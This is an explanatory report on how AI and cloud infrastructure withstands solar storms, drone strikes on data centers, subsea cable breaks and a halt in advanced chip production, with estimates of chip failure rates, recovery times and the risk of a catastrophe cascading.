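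Utilities can permanently protect transformers with blocking devices, usually capacitors placed in a transformer's connection to the ground, which stop direct current but let alternating current through. Each device can push current towards other transformers, so engineers have to study the whole network before installing any. Utilities can also keep spare transformers, but large ones cost millions of dollars, weigh hundreds of tonnes and often fit only a few sites. Both measures help against solar storms and E3 but not against E1.

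Protecting equipment from E1 involves surge filters, shielded or fiber-optic cables, better grounding and metal enclosures. EPRI ran pilot projects partly to find out what this costs, because utilities lacked realistic figures. Shielding a building is usually cheaper during construction than afterwards, so data centers now being planned could be shielded for less than existing ones. Operators of existing sites could start with the controls for power and cooling, which cost far less than the AI chips that depend on them. They could also store spare controllers unplugged in closed metal cabinets, since equipment with no cables attached is much less likely to pick up a damaging surge.

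## What happens when data centers and subsea cables are attacked?

A solar storm damages equipment over a wide area and then passes, but an attacker can come back while engineers are still making repairs. Two wars in 2026 provided the first good evidence of how large commercial clouds hold up under attack. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March, and Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers in the fall.

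### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

Early on 1 March 2026, the day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near a third Amazon data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon reported damage to the buildings and their power supply, and water damage where crews had put out fires (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*).

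Amazon's early notices blamed unnamed "objects", and the company took nearly 36 hours to confirm that these were drones, The Stack reported. Its repair estimates also kept getting longer. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* shows the estimate changing from several hours to at least a day. By 30 April it was several months, and 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

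One reason was that the attacks continued. W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported that drone activity disrupted Bahrain again in late March. The last reported strike came in early April. By then the whole Bahrain region was offline, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE's three groups of data centers. It is still working on the other two groups and has promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. It has not said how much data it lost or how many customers were affected.

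The strikes interrupted banking, payments, deliveries and business software across the Gulf. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, listed the ride-hailing app Careem, the food delivery company Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay among the services that went down. All five were running again within days, as companies moved their software to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and contact center were still down at that point. EnterpriseAM's website also failed. Its staff moved it to another region and filled in the missing data by hand from copies in the office.

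Amazon had told customers to restore their systems from remote backups, ideally in Europe, and to direct traffic away from the Gulf. Most eventually did, according to Amazon's statement in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The length of an outage therefore depended more on whether the customer had backups than on the state of the building. A company with a recent copy elsewhere lost a few days of service, while one without a copy may have lost its data permanently.

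### Why several buildings were not enough

AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, which are isolated groups of data centers. The zones in a region are within 100 km of each other so that copies of a database can stay synchronized with little delay. This design protects well against accidents, which seldom disable all the zones at once.

Attacks are different, because an enemy with a reason to attack one zone usually has the same reason to attack the next. In September, Amazon acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", as quoted in CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. Even a backup in a second region did not help if that region was in the same war. The UAE and Bahrain are several hundred kilometers apart, but a company that used one as the backup for the other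 lost both.

The surviving buildings also need room for the extra work. If a company has n equal sites and wants to survive the loss of k of them, then:

Highest safe load = (n − k) ÷ n

Yandex, which runs many of Russia's taxi, delivery, payment and cloud services, had six large data centers. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, it regularly practiced shutting one down and moving its work to the others. Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six. Two shut down entirely and the third lost several modules. Six equal sites can take over the work of a lost one if they normally run at no more than 83% of capacity, but to withstand the loss of three they would have to run at no more than 50%, which few companies could afford in peacetime.

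The effects spread far beyond Yandex's own customers. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes problems with glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes, and with taxi orders in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Some people could not access money in Yandex's payment app, and one wrote that they could not buy food. Courts reportedly postponed hearings, according to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026).

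Experts told the newspaper Kommersant that replacing the equipment would take about six months, but most services came back much sooner. Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services by 29 October, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reported that by early December people could again open 99.99% of the files in Yandex's online storage service. Business customers did worse, as Yandex permanently lost 2.84% of the data in its cloud, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), though customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing.

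The damage to Russian AI was also smaller than people first feared. An internet activist told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". Days later, Yandex said that all three of its supercomputers, which it uses to train language models, were unharmed and that it had moved them (*Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, The Moscow Times, 2026). However, the supercomputers were still offline, and the claim that they were unharmed comes from Yandex itself.

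Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, reported no disruption after drones attacked its biggest data center on 14 October. The bank may not have needed the building much yet, because the supercomputer planned for that site was not due to start work until 2027. Some commentators instead concluded that the bank's sites were better protected, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*.

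Attacks in Ukraine also had mixed effects. After a Russian attack on 23 September, about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems. One provider restored service to most of its customers within two hours, while another temporarily lost almost half its network (Antoniuk, 2026, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*). Days later, Russia hit two more data centers in Kyiv. One belonged to the telecommunications company Datagroup, which kept its services running from backup sites. The other data center had to shut down, which took several television channels off the air (Meduza, 2026, *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’*). On 19 October, a missile damaged a Datagroup data center beyond repair (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026, *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom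 data center*).

### What it takes to move abroad

To move a service to another country, a company needs a copy of its data there, spare computers to run the service, and legal permission. The copy has to exist before the attack, because a damaged data center may be unable to send data, and large transfers are slow. A dedicated 10-gigabit-per-second link takes about nine days to carry a petabyte (1,000 terabytes). The company also loses any data created after it made the last copy, so a bank that copies its records every night could lose a day of transactions.

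An AI model is much easier to copy. One that takes up a terabyte would cross the same link in under 15 minutes. Finding AI chips to run it is harder. Justin Copie, who runs the AWS partner Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce this capacity is. A company can reserve chips in advance, but it then pays for them every day, even when it doesn't need them. Without a reservation, it may have to compete with every other company leaving the same region.

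Getting legal permission to move data abroad can take the longest. Many governments require banks, hospitals and ministries to keep certain data in the country, to protect privacy or to stop foreign courts from demanding it. The UAE's central bank, for example, requires banks to keep their main records there. This rule may help explain why a bank took longer to recover than the delivery apps, although banks also have older and more complicated software.

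Ukraine also required government data to be stored in the country until parliament changed the law about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Officials then copied tax, property and other records to cloud services abroad, partly by loading them onto portable storage devices. Microsoft, which helped, reported that one of Russia's first missile attacks hit a government data center. By then ministries were already spreading their data across Europe, and within ten weeks they had moved many of the central government's most important systems. Russia, by contrast, required companies to store data in the country, which left Yandex with few places to move it. Yandex advised customers to rent backup capacity from Russian competitors. But ten days after the first Yandex site was hit, drones struck a data center serving the social network VKontakte, whose owner also runs one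 of the clouds Yandex had recommended.

Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia has a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, a set of servers that remain under Estonian control and have legal protections like those of an ordinary embassy. The arrangement depends on Estonia trusting the host country and having working network links to it.

### How cables break and how ships repair them

Most of those links run under the sea. About 600 cable systems carry nearly all data between continents. The industry records 150 to 200 faults a year, mostly from fishing gear and ships' anchors. Users seldom notice one, because the routers that direct internet traffic constantly exchange updates on which networks they can reach. When a cable fails, they reroute its traffic, usually within minutes. A detour of 10,000 km adds about a tenth of a second to a round trip. The bigger problem is congestion if the remaining cables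 are already nearly full.

Engineers find a break by sending a pulse of light down the fiber and timing its reflection. A ship then lifts the two ends, splices in a new piece and lowers the cable back to the seabed. The work takes days, but the ship may first have to wait for good weather, permits or another repair, and it cannot work safely where there is fighting. The Verge reported in 2024 that the world had 77 cable ships, of which only 22 were designated for repairs. At the usual number of faults, each of those 22 ships would make seven to nine repairs a year, which is manageable. But if 30 cables broke in a region with three ships, and each repair took ten days, fixing them all would take 100 days.

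Seventeen cables through the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). When three cables there broke in February 2024, one Hong Kong operator estimated that the damage affected a quarter of the traffic between Asia and Europe. Traffic moved to other routes, but repairs took months, partly because Yemen's rival authorities had to agree to them. During the Iran war, both the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz were conflict zones. Doug Madory, an internet analyst, warned that closing both to cable traffic at once would be "a globally disruptive event".

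### Sabotage, suspicion and accident

A ship that drags its anchor over a cable does the same damage whether or not the crew meant to, so investigators often cannot establish intent. The main incidents since 2024 fall across the whole range:

| Date | Place | What investigators or courts found |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Red Sea | Probably a side effect of war: the anchor of the *Rubymar*, which sank after a Houthi missile hit it |
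| November 2024 | Baltic, two cables | Suspected sabotage: Swedish investigators could not determine whether the Chinese ship *Yi Peng 3* acted deliberately |
| December 2024 | Gulf of Finland, one power and four data cables | Suspected sabotage: a Finnish court dismissed charges against officers of the *Eagle S* for lack of jurisdiction |
| January 2025 | Baltic, Latvia to Sweden | Accident: Swedish prosecutors ruled out sabotage by the *Vezhen* |
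| January 2025 | Northern Taiwan | Suspected sabotage: Taiwan blamed a Chinese-linked freighter, whose owner denied it |
| February 2025 | Taiwan to the Penghu islands | Proven in court: a Chinese captain received three years in prison |
| September 2025 | Red Sea, near Jeddah | Probably an accident with a ship's anchor |
| December 2025 | Gulf of Finland | Suspected sabotage: Finland seized the cargo ship *Fitburg* |
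| January 2026 | Off Latvia | Unexplained: police searched a ship and found nothing linking it to the damage |

Only one of these nine cases ended with a conviction for deliberate damage, and the verdict did not establish that a government had ordered it. Some of the others may also have been deliberate, because a state that wanted to cut cables would have good reason to make the damage look like poor seamanship. For a hospital that uses AI running in another country, the number of cables that break at once matters more than the cause. None of the Baltic incidents caused a long national outage, because Finland, Sweden and the Baltic states have other cables and links over land.

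Islands have fewer alternatives when cables fail. In February 2023, two cable breaks left about 14,000 people on Taiwan's Matsu islands with very slow internet for about seven weeks. Both cables failed again in January 2025, but a stronger microwave link kept the islands connected. The government blamed natural wear for the 2025 failures.

### Which AI services would survive without foreign links

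If a country lost all its international cables, an AI service would keep working only if everything it needed was inside the country. Models that run on phones, in cars or on a hospital's own computers would be safest. A large model in a domestic data center could also keep running, unless it relied on servers abroad to check users' passwords or licenses. Some AWS services that relied on such checks abroad failed during the October 2025 outage. Most countries have few data centers that can run the largest models, so they would lose access to many of the best models.

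Officials could use a small satellite or microwave link to keep AI advice available to hospitals and emergency services in text form, because text takes up little space. An answer of 1,000 words is about 6 kilobytes, so a link of one gigabit per second could in principle carry about 20,000 of them every second. Sending a single 250-megabyte medical scan over the same link would take about two seconds. Officials would need to decide beforehand who could use the link, and stop everyone else from filling it with video.

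An essential service in a country at risk of war needs copies of its data and models both at home and abroad. The domestic copy can still be used if the country loses its cables, but it is exposed to strikes like those on Yandex. The foreign copy would survive those strikes, but it can be used only while the country still has a connection to it.

### Why data centers become targets

Armed forces increasingly use the same cloud companies as banks and delivery apps. Kahn reports that Pentagon networks run partly on commercial clouds, and that the US military has used Anthropic's model Claude on AWS for some intelligence work. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the Gulf strikes and cited Amazon's support for the US military. Nobody has shown that the strikes affected American operations. The US keeps its classified cloud work in separate facilities, so the strikes may have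 harmed civilians almost exclusively.

Greater dependence on an AI system gives enemies more reason to attack it. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* cites exercises in which Maven, an American system for choosing targets and planning logistics, let 20 people do work that had required 2,000. If an army cut its staff to match and the system then failed, it would have only 1% of the people it needed for that work.

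Military use of AI only partly explains these attacks. Russia and Ukraine were already attacking each other's power plants, refineries and warehouses, and data centers might well have been next even if armies didn't use AI. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, expects such attacks to become more common as AI becomes more important. Attacks in two wars in one year fit that expectation, but both wars involved countries that were already bombing each other's infrastructure.

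### The legal argument over mixed sites

Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an army may attack an object only if the object contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but most lawyers regard this rule as binding on all states. A data center that runs a targeting system could meet the test even if most of its customers were civilians. The attacker would still have to check the target, take precautions, and call off the attack if the expected civilian harm was excessive compared with the military gain.

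Lawyers disagree about how to apply this to cloud computing. Some argue that any real military use makes the whole building a lawful target, and that the attacker must consider its civilian customers only when weighing the harm. Others argue that if the military servers are in a separate hall or building, the attacker must treat the rest as civilian. But cloud software moves work between machines automatically, so the cloud company's customers don't know which building is doing military work, and an attacker may not know either.

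Lawyers also disagree about what counts as harm. The rule covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, and most lawyers would not count the inconvenience of a broken delivery app. There is a stronger case for counting deaths in a hospital that loses its records, if the attacker could have foreseen them. The Tallinn Manual, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought data is not an "object". The International Committee of the Red Cross worries that this view leaves essential civilian data unprotected. Under it, the loss of every customer's files in Bahrain might count only for its effects on people and equipment.

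The public justifications for the 2026 strikes are weak. Iran's Fars News Agency said the aim in Bahrain was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy, but the law requires an attacker to establish that role before the strike. Russia says the five Ukrainian data centers it hit in October supported Ukraine's army, according to *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Ukraine called its strikes on Yandex a response to Russian attacks. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol, which forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so each strike needs its own military justification.

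Governments could reduce the problem by keeping military work in separate buildings. The protocol already calls for them to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as they can. Separation would cost more, and it would help only if the enemy knew about it and respected it.

### How much distance protects

Most of the world's AI capacity is far from these wars. The Gulf states host about 2 gigawatts of data centers, less than a third of the combined maximum demand of northern Virginia's two main clusters. Iran damaged two of Amazon's 39 cloud regions, and Chan described the disruption in early March as localized and limited. The faulty database entry in Virginia in October 2025 destroyed nothing, but it caused an outage that disrupted businesses around the world for less than a day. So far, outages caused by attacks have been narrower but much longer than those caused by software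 faults.

That could change if a war reached one of the largest clusters. Northern Virginia had about 13% of the world's data center capacity in 2024. To take over all of its work, data centers elsewhere would need about 15% more capacity than they normally use, in the right places and with the right chips. Ordinary websites might manage with less by slowing down. AI services would have more trouble, because their vendors already run short of computing capacity at busy times.

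## How long would AI capacity last if advanced chip production stopped?

When an attack destroys a data center, the owner can usually order new chips, but nobody could if the factories that make AI chips stopped production. The world would have to manage with the chips it already had, which would probably keep working for years. AI capacity, which has been more than doubling every year, would suddenly stop growing.

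### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia designs about half of the AI chips sold, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. Apart from Huawei, these companies have the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) make nearly all of their chips. TSMC's factories, called fabs, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory in a single package, using a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

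Packaging and memory limit AI chip production more than processor manufacturing does. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. Most of the remaining processor output went into products such as phones and ordinary computers.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but a smaller share of all advanced chips. According to SemiMedia, the research firm TrendForce put that smaller share at 68% of capacity in 2023 and expects it to be about 55% of output by 2030, so it is probably a little over 60% in 2026. Samsung and Intel can also make very advanced processors, and both had chips of the newest "2-nanometer" generation on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

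TSMC is also building in Arizona, where its first fab is now increasing production, five years after construction began at the site (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). A second fab was due to receive its equipment in late 2026 and a third in September 2027. The company plans 12 fabs in the state, at a cost of $265 billion (Chen, 2026, *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*). But it is also expanding in Taiwan, whose economy minister said in July that TSMC had announced 16 fabs and packaging plants on the island and that the United States could never match that number (TechNews, 2026, *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到*).

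A fab in Arizona cannot yet fully replace one in Taiwan. In early 2026, chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. In June, TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor to do more of this work in the United States, but new packaging lines take time to build.

### Three sizes of shock

The smallest of the three shocks would stop production only in Taiwan. An earthquake would probably stop it only briefly. After a strong one in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours. A blockade could last much longer. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates over 40% of its electricity, so the fabs could run short of power within weeks even if nobody attacked them. They could restart once the blockade ended.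 After an invasion they might never restart, because fighting could destroy them, and whoever controlled the buildings would still need foreign machines, foreign spare parts and the cooperation of TSMC's engineers.

If Taiwan stopped making chips, the rest of the world would still have almost 40% of advanced processor output, about three times the 12% that AI chips used in 2025. AI companies could outbid phone makers for it. But they would first have to redesign their chips for Samsung's or Intel's process, and getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, according to Stratechery. They would also have lost most of their packaging capacity. The supply of AI chips would therefore fall steeply and then partly recover.

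A wider war that included South Korea and Japan, or the loss of ASML, could eventually stop all leading-edge chip production. Data centers could then no longer get new processors, high-bandwidth memory or the fastest network switches. They could still buy pumps, fans, power supplies and simple controllers, because many countries make those with older technology.

In the worst case, the supply of spare parts would also stop, for example after a collapse in world trade. A data center could then lose the use of thousands of working chips because it could not replace a part in its cooling system.

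### What would happen to growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chips in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity has since grown about 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth applies to the whole stock, the total is now around 40 million H100-equivalents. The true number could easily be 50% higher or a third lower, because chip companies seldom publish exact sales.

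New supply would end almost at once, although working capacity might rise for a few more months as companies installed chips they had already received. With capacity growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, about 62% of the world's total would be less than a year old when production stopped, and 85% would be less than two years old.

Because the stock is growing rapidly, it would also take little production to keep it from shrinking. One year's output is about 62% of the stock, so if 9% of chips failed each year, factories could replace them with about 15% of their former output. After a shock limited to Taiwan, the fabs in Arizona, South Korea and elsewhere might well reach that output within a few years, if they solved the packaging problem. World capacity would then level off not far below its level when Taiwan stopped producing chips.

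### How fast the stock would shrink

With no new chips at all, the stock shrinks each year by the fraction that fails, q:

Share of chips left after t years = (1 − q)^t

| Share failing each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half gone after about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 74% | 23 years |
| 9% | 91% | 62% | 39% | 7 years |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 3 years |

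If 9% of chips failed each year, about 25 million H100-equivalents would be left after five years, roughly what the world had six months ago. Even if 20% failed each year, capacity would fall over five years only to its level of about 14 months ago.

The formula assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. If chips instead wear out with age, the decline starts slowly and then speeds up. To estimate Nvidia's total computing power, Epoch AI assumed an average life of five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. On that assumption, 91% of a new batch would still work after three years, 50% after five and 2% after eight. Because most of the world's chips are about the same age, many could fail within a few years of each other. Five years may be too short an average, because Epoch chose it as a midpoint between the figures from two studies of failures, and it regards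 both figures as lower bounds.

### Where the 9% comes from

One of those two studies is by Meta, which trained a large language model on 16,384 H100s. According to TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024), the training run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta traced 148 of these interruptions to the AI chips or the links between them, and 72 to the chips' memory. That is 220 failures among 16,384 chips, or 1.3% in 54 days, which is about 9% a year. Epoch counts 268 chip-related failures in the same run, which would make the annual rate 11%.

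Both figures probably overstate permanent losses. The chips in a training run work in step, so a fault in one can stop the others, and Meta counted interruptions that were fixed by a restart as well as those that required a new chip.

Many AI chip faults can be fixed with a restart. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, examined 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. They counted 63,253 errors on its 848 older AI chips. Technicians could clear most kinds of error by resetting the chip or restarting the machine, and a single faulty chip caused more than half of the errors. Fewer than 1% of the chips had the serious memory faults that probably led staff to replace them. The study does not give a full count of replacements, so total losses may have been higher. Delta's chips were also used less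 heavily than most commercial ones, as they were busy only 40–50% of the time.

The Meta figure could also be too low because it covers less than two months of a chip's life, and chips may fail more often after a year or more of heavy use.

### How long older machines lasted

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran for almost seven years with 18,688 Nvidia chips. Epoch cites research that found an average of 2.9 years between failures for each chip. If all of those failures had been permanent, only about 36% of the chips would have lasted three years, but Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the survival data as showing that over 95% of the chips in the best-cooled part of the cabinets did. After six years, between about 60% and 90% of these chips were still working, depending on their exact position, which implies losses of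 roughly 2% to 8% a year.

Titan's operators also had to rework faulty chip assemblies and circuit boards while it was in use. Its record therefore includes manufacturing defects that newer machines may not have, and repairs that would be impossible without spare parts.

Evidence from other machines is thinner but supports the same conclusion. Titan's successor, Summit, had over 27,000 chips and ran from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge ever replaced them wholesale. Google has said that some of its AI chips were still running at full load after eight years. In February 2026, the head of Amazon Web Services said it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Companies have an interest in making their hardware sound durable, but a former employee could easily contradict the A100 claim.

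The best-known opposing claim is that AI chips in data centers last only one to three years. TrendForce repeated it from the website Tom's Hardware, which attributed it to an architect at Google's parent company. Goedecke traced it to a social media post by an anonymous investor quoting an anonymous Google employee. The quotation apparently came from a service that pays insiders by the hour for interviews. The employee may be right about some heavily used chips, but gave no failure data. A 20% annual loss is therefore a reasonable pessimistic case for a data center that can get spare parts, and an annual loss of 3% to 9% is more likely.

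### Why investors expect shorter lives

Investors also argue about how long AI chips last, but they mostly mean how long a chip makes money. Companies often spread the cost of their chips over five or six years in their accounts. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that this is too long, because each new generation does more work for the same electricity and makes the old one less profitable to run. The rent for an H100 fell from a peak of more than $8 an hour to about $2.10 in December 2025. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release until the last of the very largest models was trained on it, and found a median of 3.9 years.

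None of these numbers measures how long a chip can keep working. If production ended, no better chips would arrive to compete with the old ones, so rents would rise and owners would keep running hardware they would otherwise scrap. A chip's economic life would become much closer to its physical life.

### What would slow or speed the decline

Owners could make chips last longer by running them less hard and keeping them cooler, though nobody has published good data on how much this helps. They could also reuse parts from broken machines. Suppose a server has eight AI chips, needs all eight to run a large model, and loses 9% of its chips a year. Only 47% of servers would still work fully after one year, and only 2% after five. Moving good chips from broken servers into others could keep 62% of servers fully working after five years. Some newer designs fix several chips to one board, which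 makes it harder to move individual chips.

Other equipment could fail sooner than the chips. Suppose that, besides the 9% of chips lost each year, networking failures put 5% of capacity out of use, and power and cooling failures another 5%. If nobody could replace any of it, 82% of capacity would survive each year (0.91 × 0.95 × 0.95). After five years 37% would be left, compared with 62% if only chips were lost. A shock that also stopped the supply of spare parts could therefore turn a moderate decline into something close to the pessimistic case, even if the chips were just as reliable.

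Better software would counteract chip failures. An efficiency gain of 10% a year would make up for losing 9% of the chips, and recent gains have been far larger. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Part of that fall came from better chips and lower prices, and those gains would end with chip production. Developers also need computing power to find new efficiency gains. Still, even a tenth of the slowest improvement Epoch observed would more than offset most plausible failure rates for several years.

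### Who would get the remaining compute

If production stopped, five companies would control most of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch. Unless governments stepped in, these companies would probably honor existing contracts and then sell any remaining capacity to the highest bidder.

Selling computing to the highest bidder would work fairly well for some essential services. A hospital that uses AI to read emergency scans gets a lot of value from a small amount of computing, so it could outbid someone making videos for fun. If rents rose only to their old peak, the computing would cost about four times as much as in late 2025. A rich hospital could afford that, but a poor one might not, and it would be bidding against software companies and banks as well as hobbyists.

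AI developers could also free up capacity. They divide their compute between research, training new models and running existing ones for customers, as Epoch AI describes. If a developer that uses 60% of its compute for research and training switched that share to serving customers, it could serve two and a half times as many requests. If 9% of its chips then failed each year, its capacity for customers would take almost ten years to fall back to the original level. Developers would be reluctant to switch because they would give up on better models while their rivals might not. A government could order them to, much as the United States used emergency powers during COVID-19 to put its own ventilator orders ahead of other customers'. It would first need to know which services were essential and how much compute each used, and no public register records this.

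Rationing between countries would be harsher. Epoch estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. If the US government decided that compute was too scarce to export, a country that rents AI from American data centers could be served after American customers or cut off.

China makes some AI chips of its own. Huawei's chips come from a separate supply chain and made up about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025. But China also relies on imports. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's compute at the end of that year.

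### How long rebuilding would take

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in early 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build, so money spent in 2026 would add little to supply before 2028. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years, from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024. Production can start sooner if the building is already finished. Equipment for the second Arizona fab was due to start arriving in late 2026, and Focus Taiwan reports that commercial production should begin there in the second half of 2027.

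Those timetables depend on TSMC's experienced engineers and on suppliers that are working normally. After a war in Taiwan, several companies would be trying to build fabs at once with fewer of both. A shortage of lithography machines could also delay them. ASML has recently shipped roughly 50 EUV machines a year, so if a war destroyed 150, replacing them would take its entire output for about three years.

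Large new fabs would therefore realistically take about three to five years to replace a meaningful part of Taiwan's output, and longer if the shock had also damaged ASML or the memory makers. If 9% of chips failed each year, 75% of the world's stock would be left after three years and 62% after five. At a 20% annual failure rate, those figures would be 51% and 33%.

### Would a Taiwan war harm AI services or only AI progress?

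These figures support the view that a war over Taiwan would slow AI progress more than it would harm existing services. Most AI chips are thousands of kilometers from Taiwan and would keep running. Progress depends more on new chips. Epoch estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers could not sustain that growth for long with a fixed stock of chips. They could still look for better methods, but would have to run fewer and smaller experiments.

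The argument is weaker for a society that was counting on growth. Suppose organizations had planned for capacity to grow 2.6-fold each year. One year after production stopped, with 9% of chips lost to failures, they would have 35% of the compute they had planned for. After two years, with 17% of chips lost, they would have 12%. Almost all of the shortfall would come from the missing growth.

The danger from that shortfall would depend on what people had already done because they expected the growth. A company that had hoped to use AI agents for customer service next year would keep its staff. But a hospital that had already let radiologists go, or stopped training new ones, because it expected cheap AI to cover the work would have too few radiologists and too little AI. Companies already want more compute than they can get, so there would be little to spare for the hospital.

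A war would also raise demand for the same chips. Armed forces would want them for intelligence and planning, and companies would want them for defending their networks against cyberattacks. This would be a slow joint failure, because the war would cut off the supply of new chips while adding to the work of existing ones.

Existing services might suffer more from a shortage of ordinary chips. Taiwan also makes processors for phones, cars, network equipment and hospital machines. In 2025, demand for AI chips alone raised the price of memory for phones and cars. A hospital's AI vendor could still be running normally while the hospital waited months for a new scanner or a replacement network switch.

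## Could losing AI turn a survivable disaster into a global catastrophe?

A chip shortage that leaves a hospital with too few radiologists is serious, but it is far from a global catastrophe. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which regions would cope best with global catastrophes, defines them as disasters that kill at least 10% of the world's population within months or years. Today that would be over 800 million people. An existential catastrophe is worse still, because humanity dies out or never recovers.

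Losing AI could cause deaths on that scale only by making another disaster much worse. The argument that it could do so has five premises:

1. Essential services such as food, water, power and medicine come to need AI.
2. The fallbacks disappear.
3. One disaster removes AI over a wide area and for a long time.
4. The failures cascade into other services.
5. Recovery itself needs AI, so the damage lasts.

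If each premise had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 3%. At 80% each, the chance would be about 33%. Nobody has estimated the real probabilities, but by this arithmetic, moderate increases in several of them at once could raise the overall risk about tenfold.

### Why backups disappear

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that technology tends to make societies more fragile until some shock causes a complete collapse. Farming is one example. A family farm once needed a blacksmith and draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbors if it lost them. A modern farm may need satellite navigation, chips from distant factories and software on remote servers. If the servers fail, a dairy farmer may not know what feed is in stock or how much to order, and may be unable to feed the cows.

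Manheim's simplest model is a system that needs all of its N parts, where each part fails independently with its own probability F:

Chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − F_N)

If each part has a 1% chance of failing, a system that needs every part to work fails about 3% of the time with three parts and about 40% of the time with 50. If every part has a backup that also fails 1% of the time, independently of the part it replaces, the 50-part system fails only about 0.5% of the time. A complex system can therefore be quite safe as long as it keeps its backups.

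Manheim gives several reasons to expect that people won't keep the means to manage without AI. Farmers throw away old equipment, and older workers take their techniques with them when they leave. A company can lose no more than it has, even if its failure costs other people far more, so it spends less on backups than would be best for society. Moderate spending can even make matters worse, because if failures become rare but not impossible, people keep building on the system, and by the time it fails they can no longer return to the previous one.

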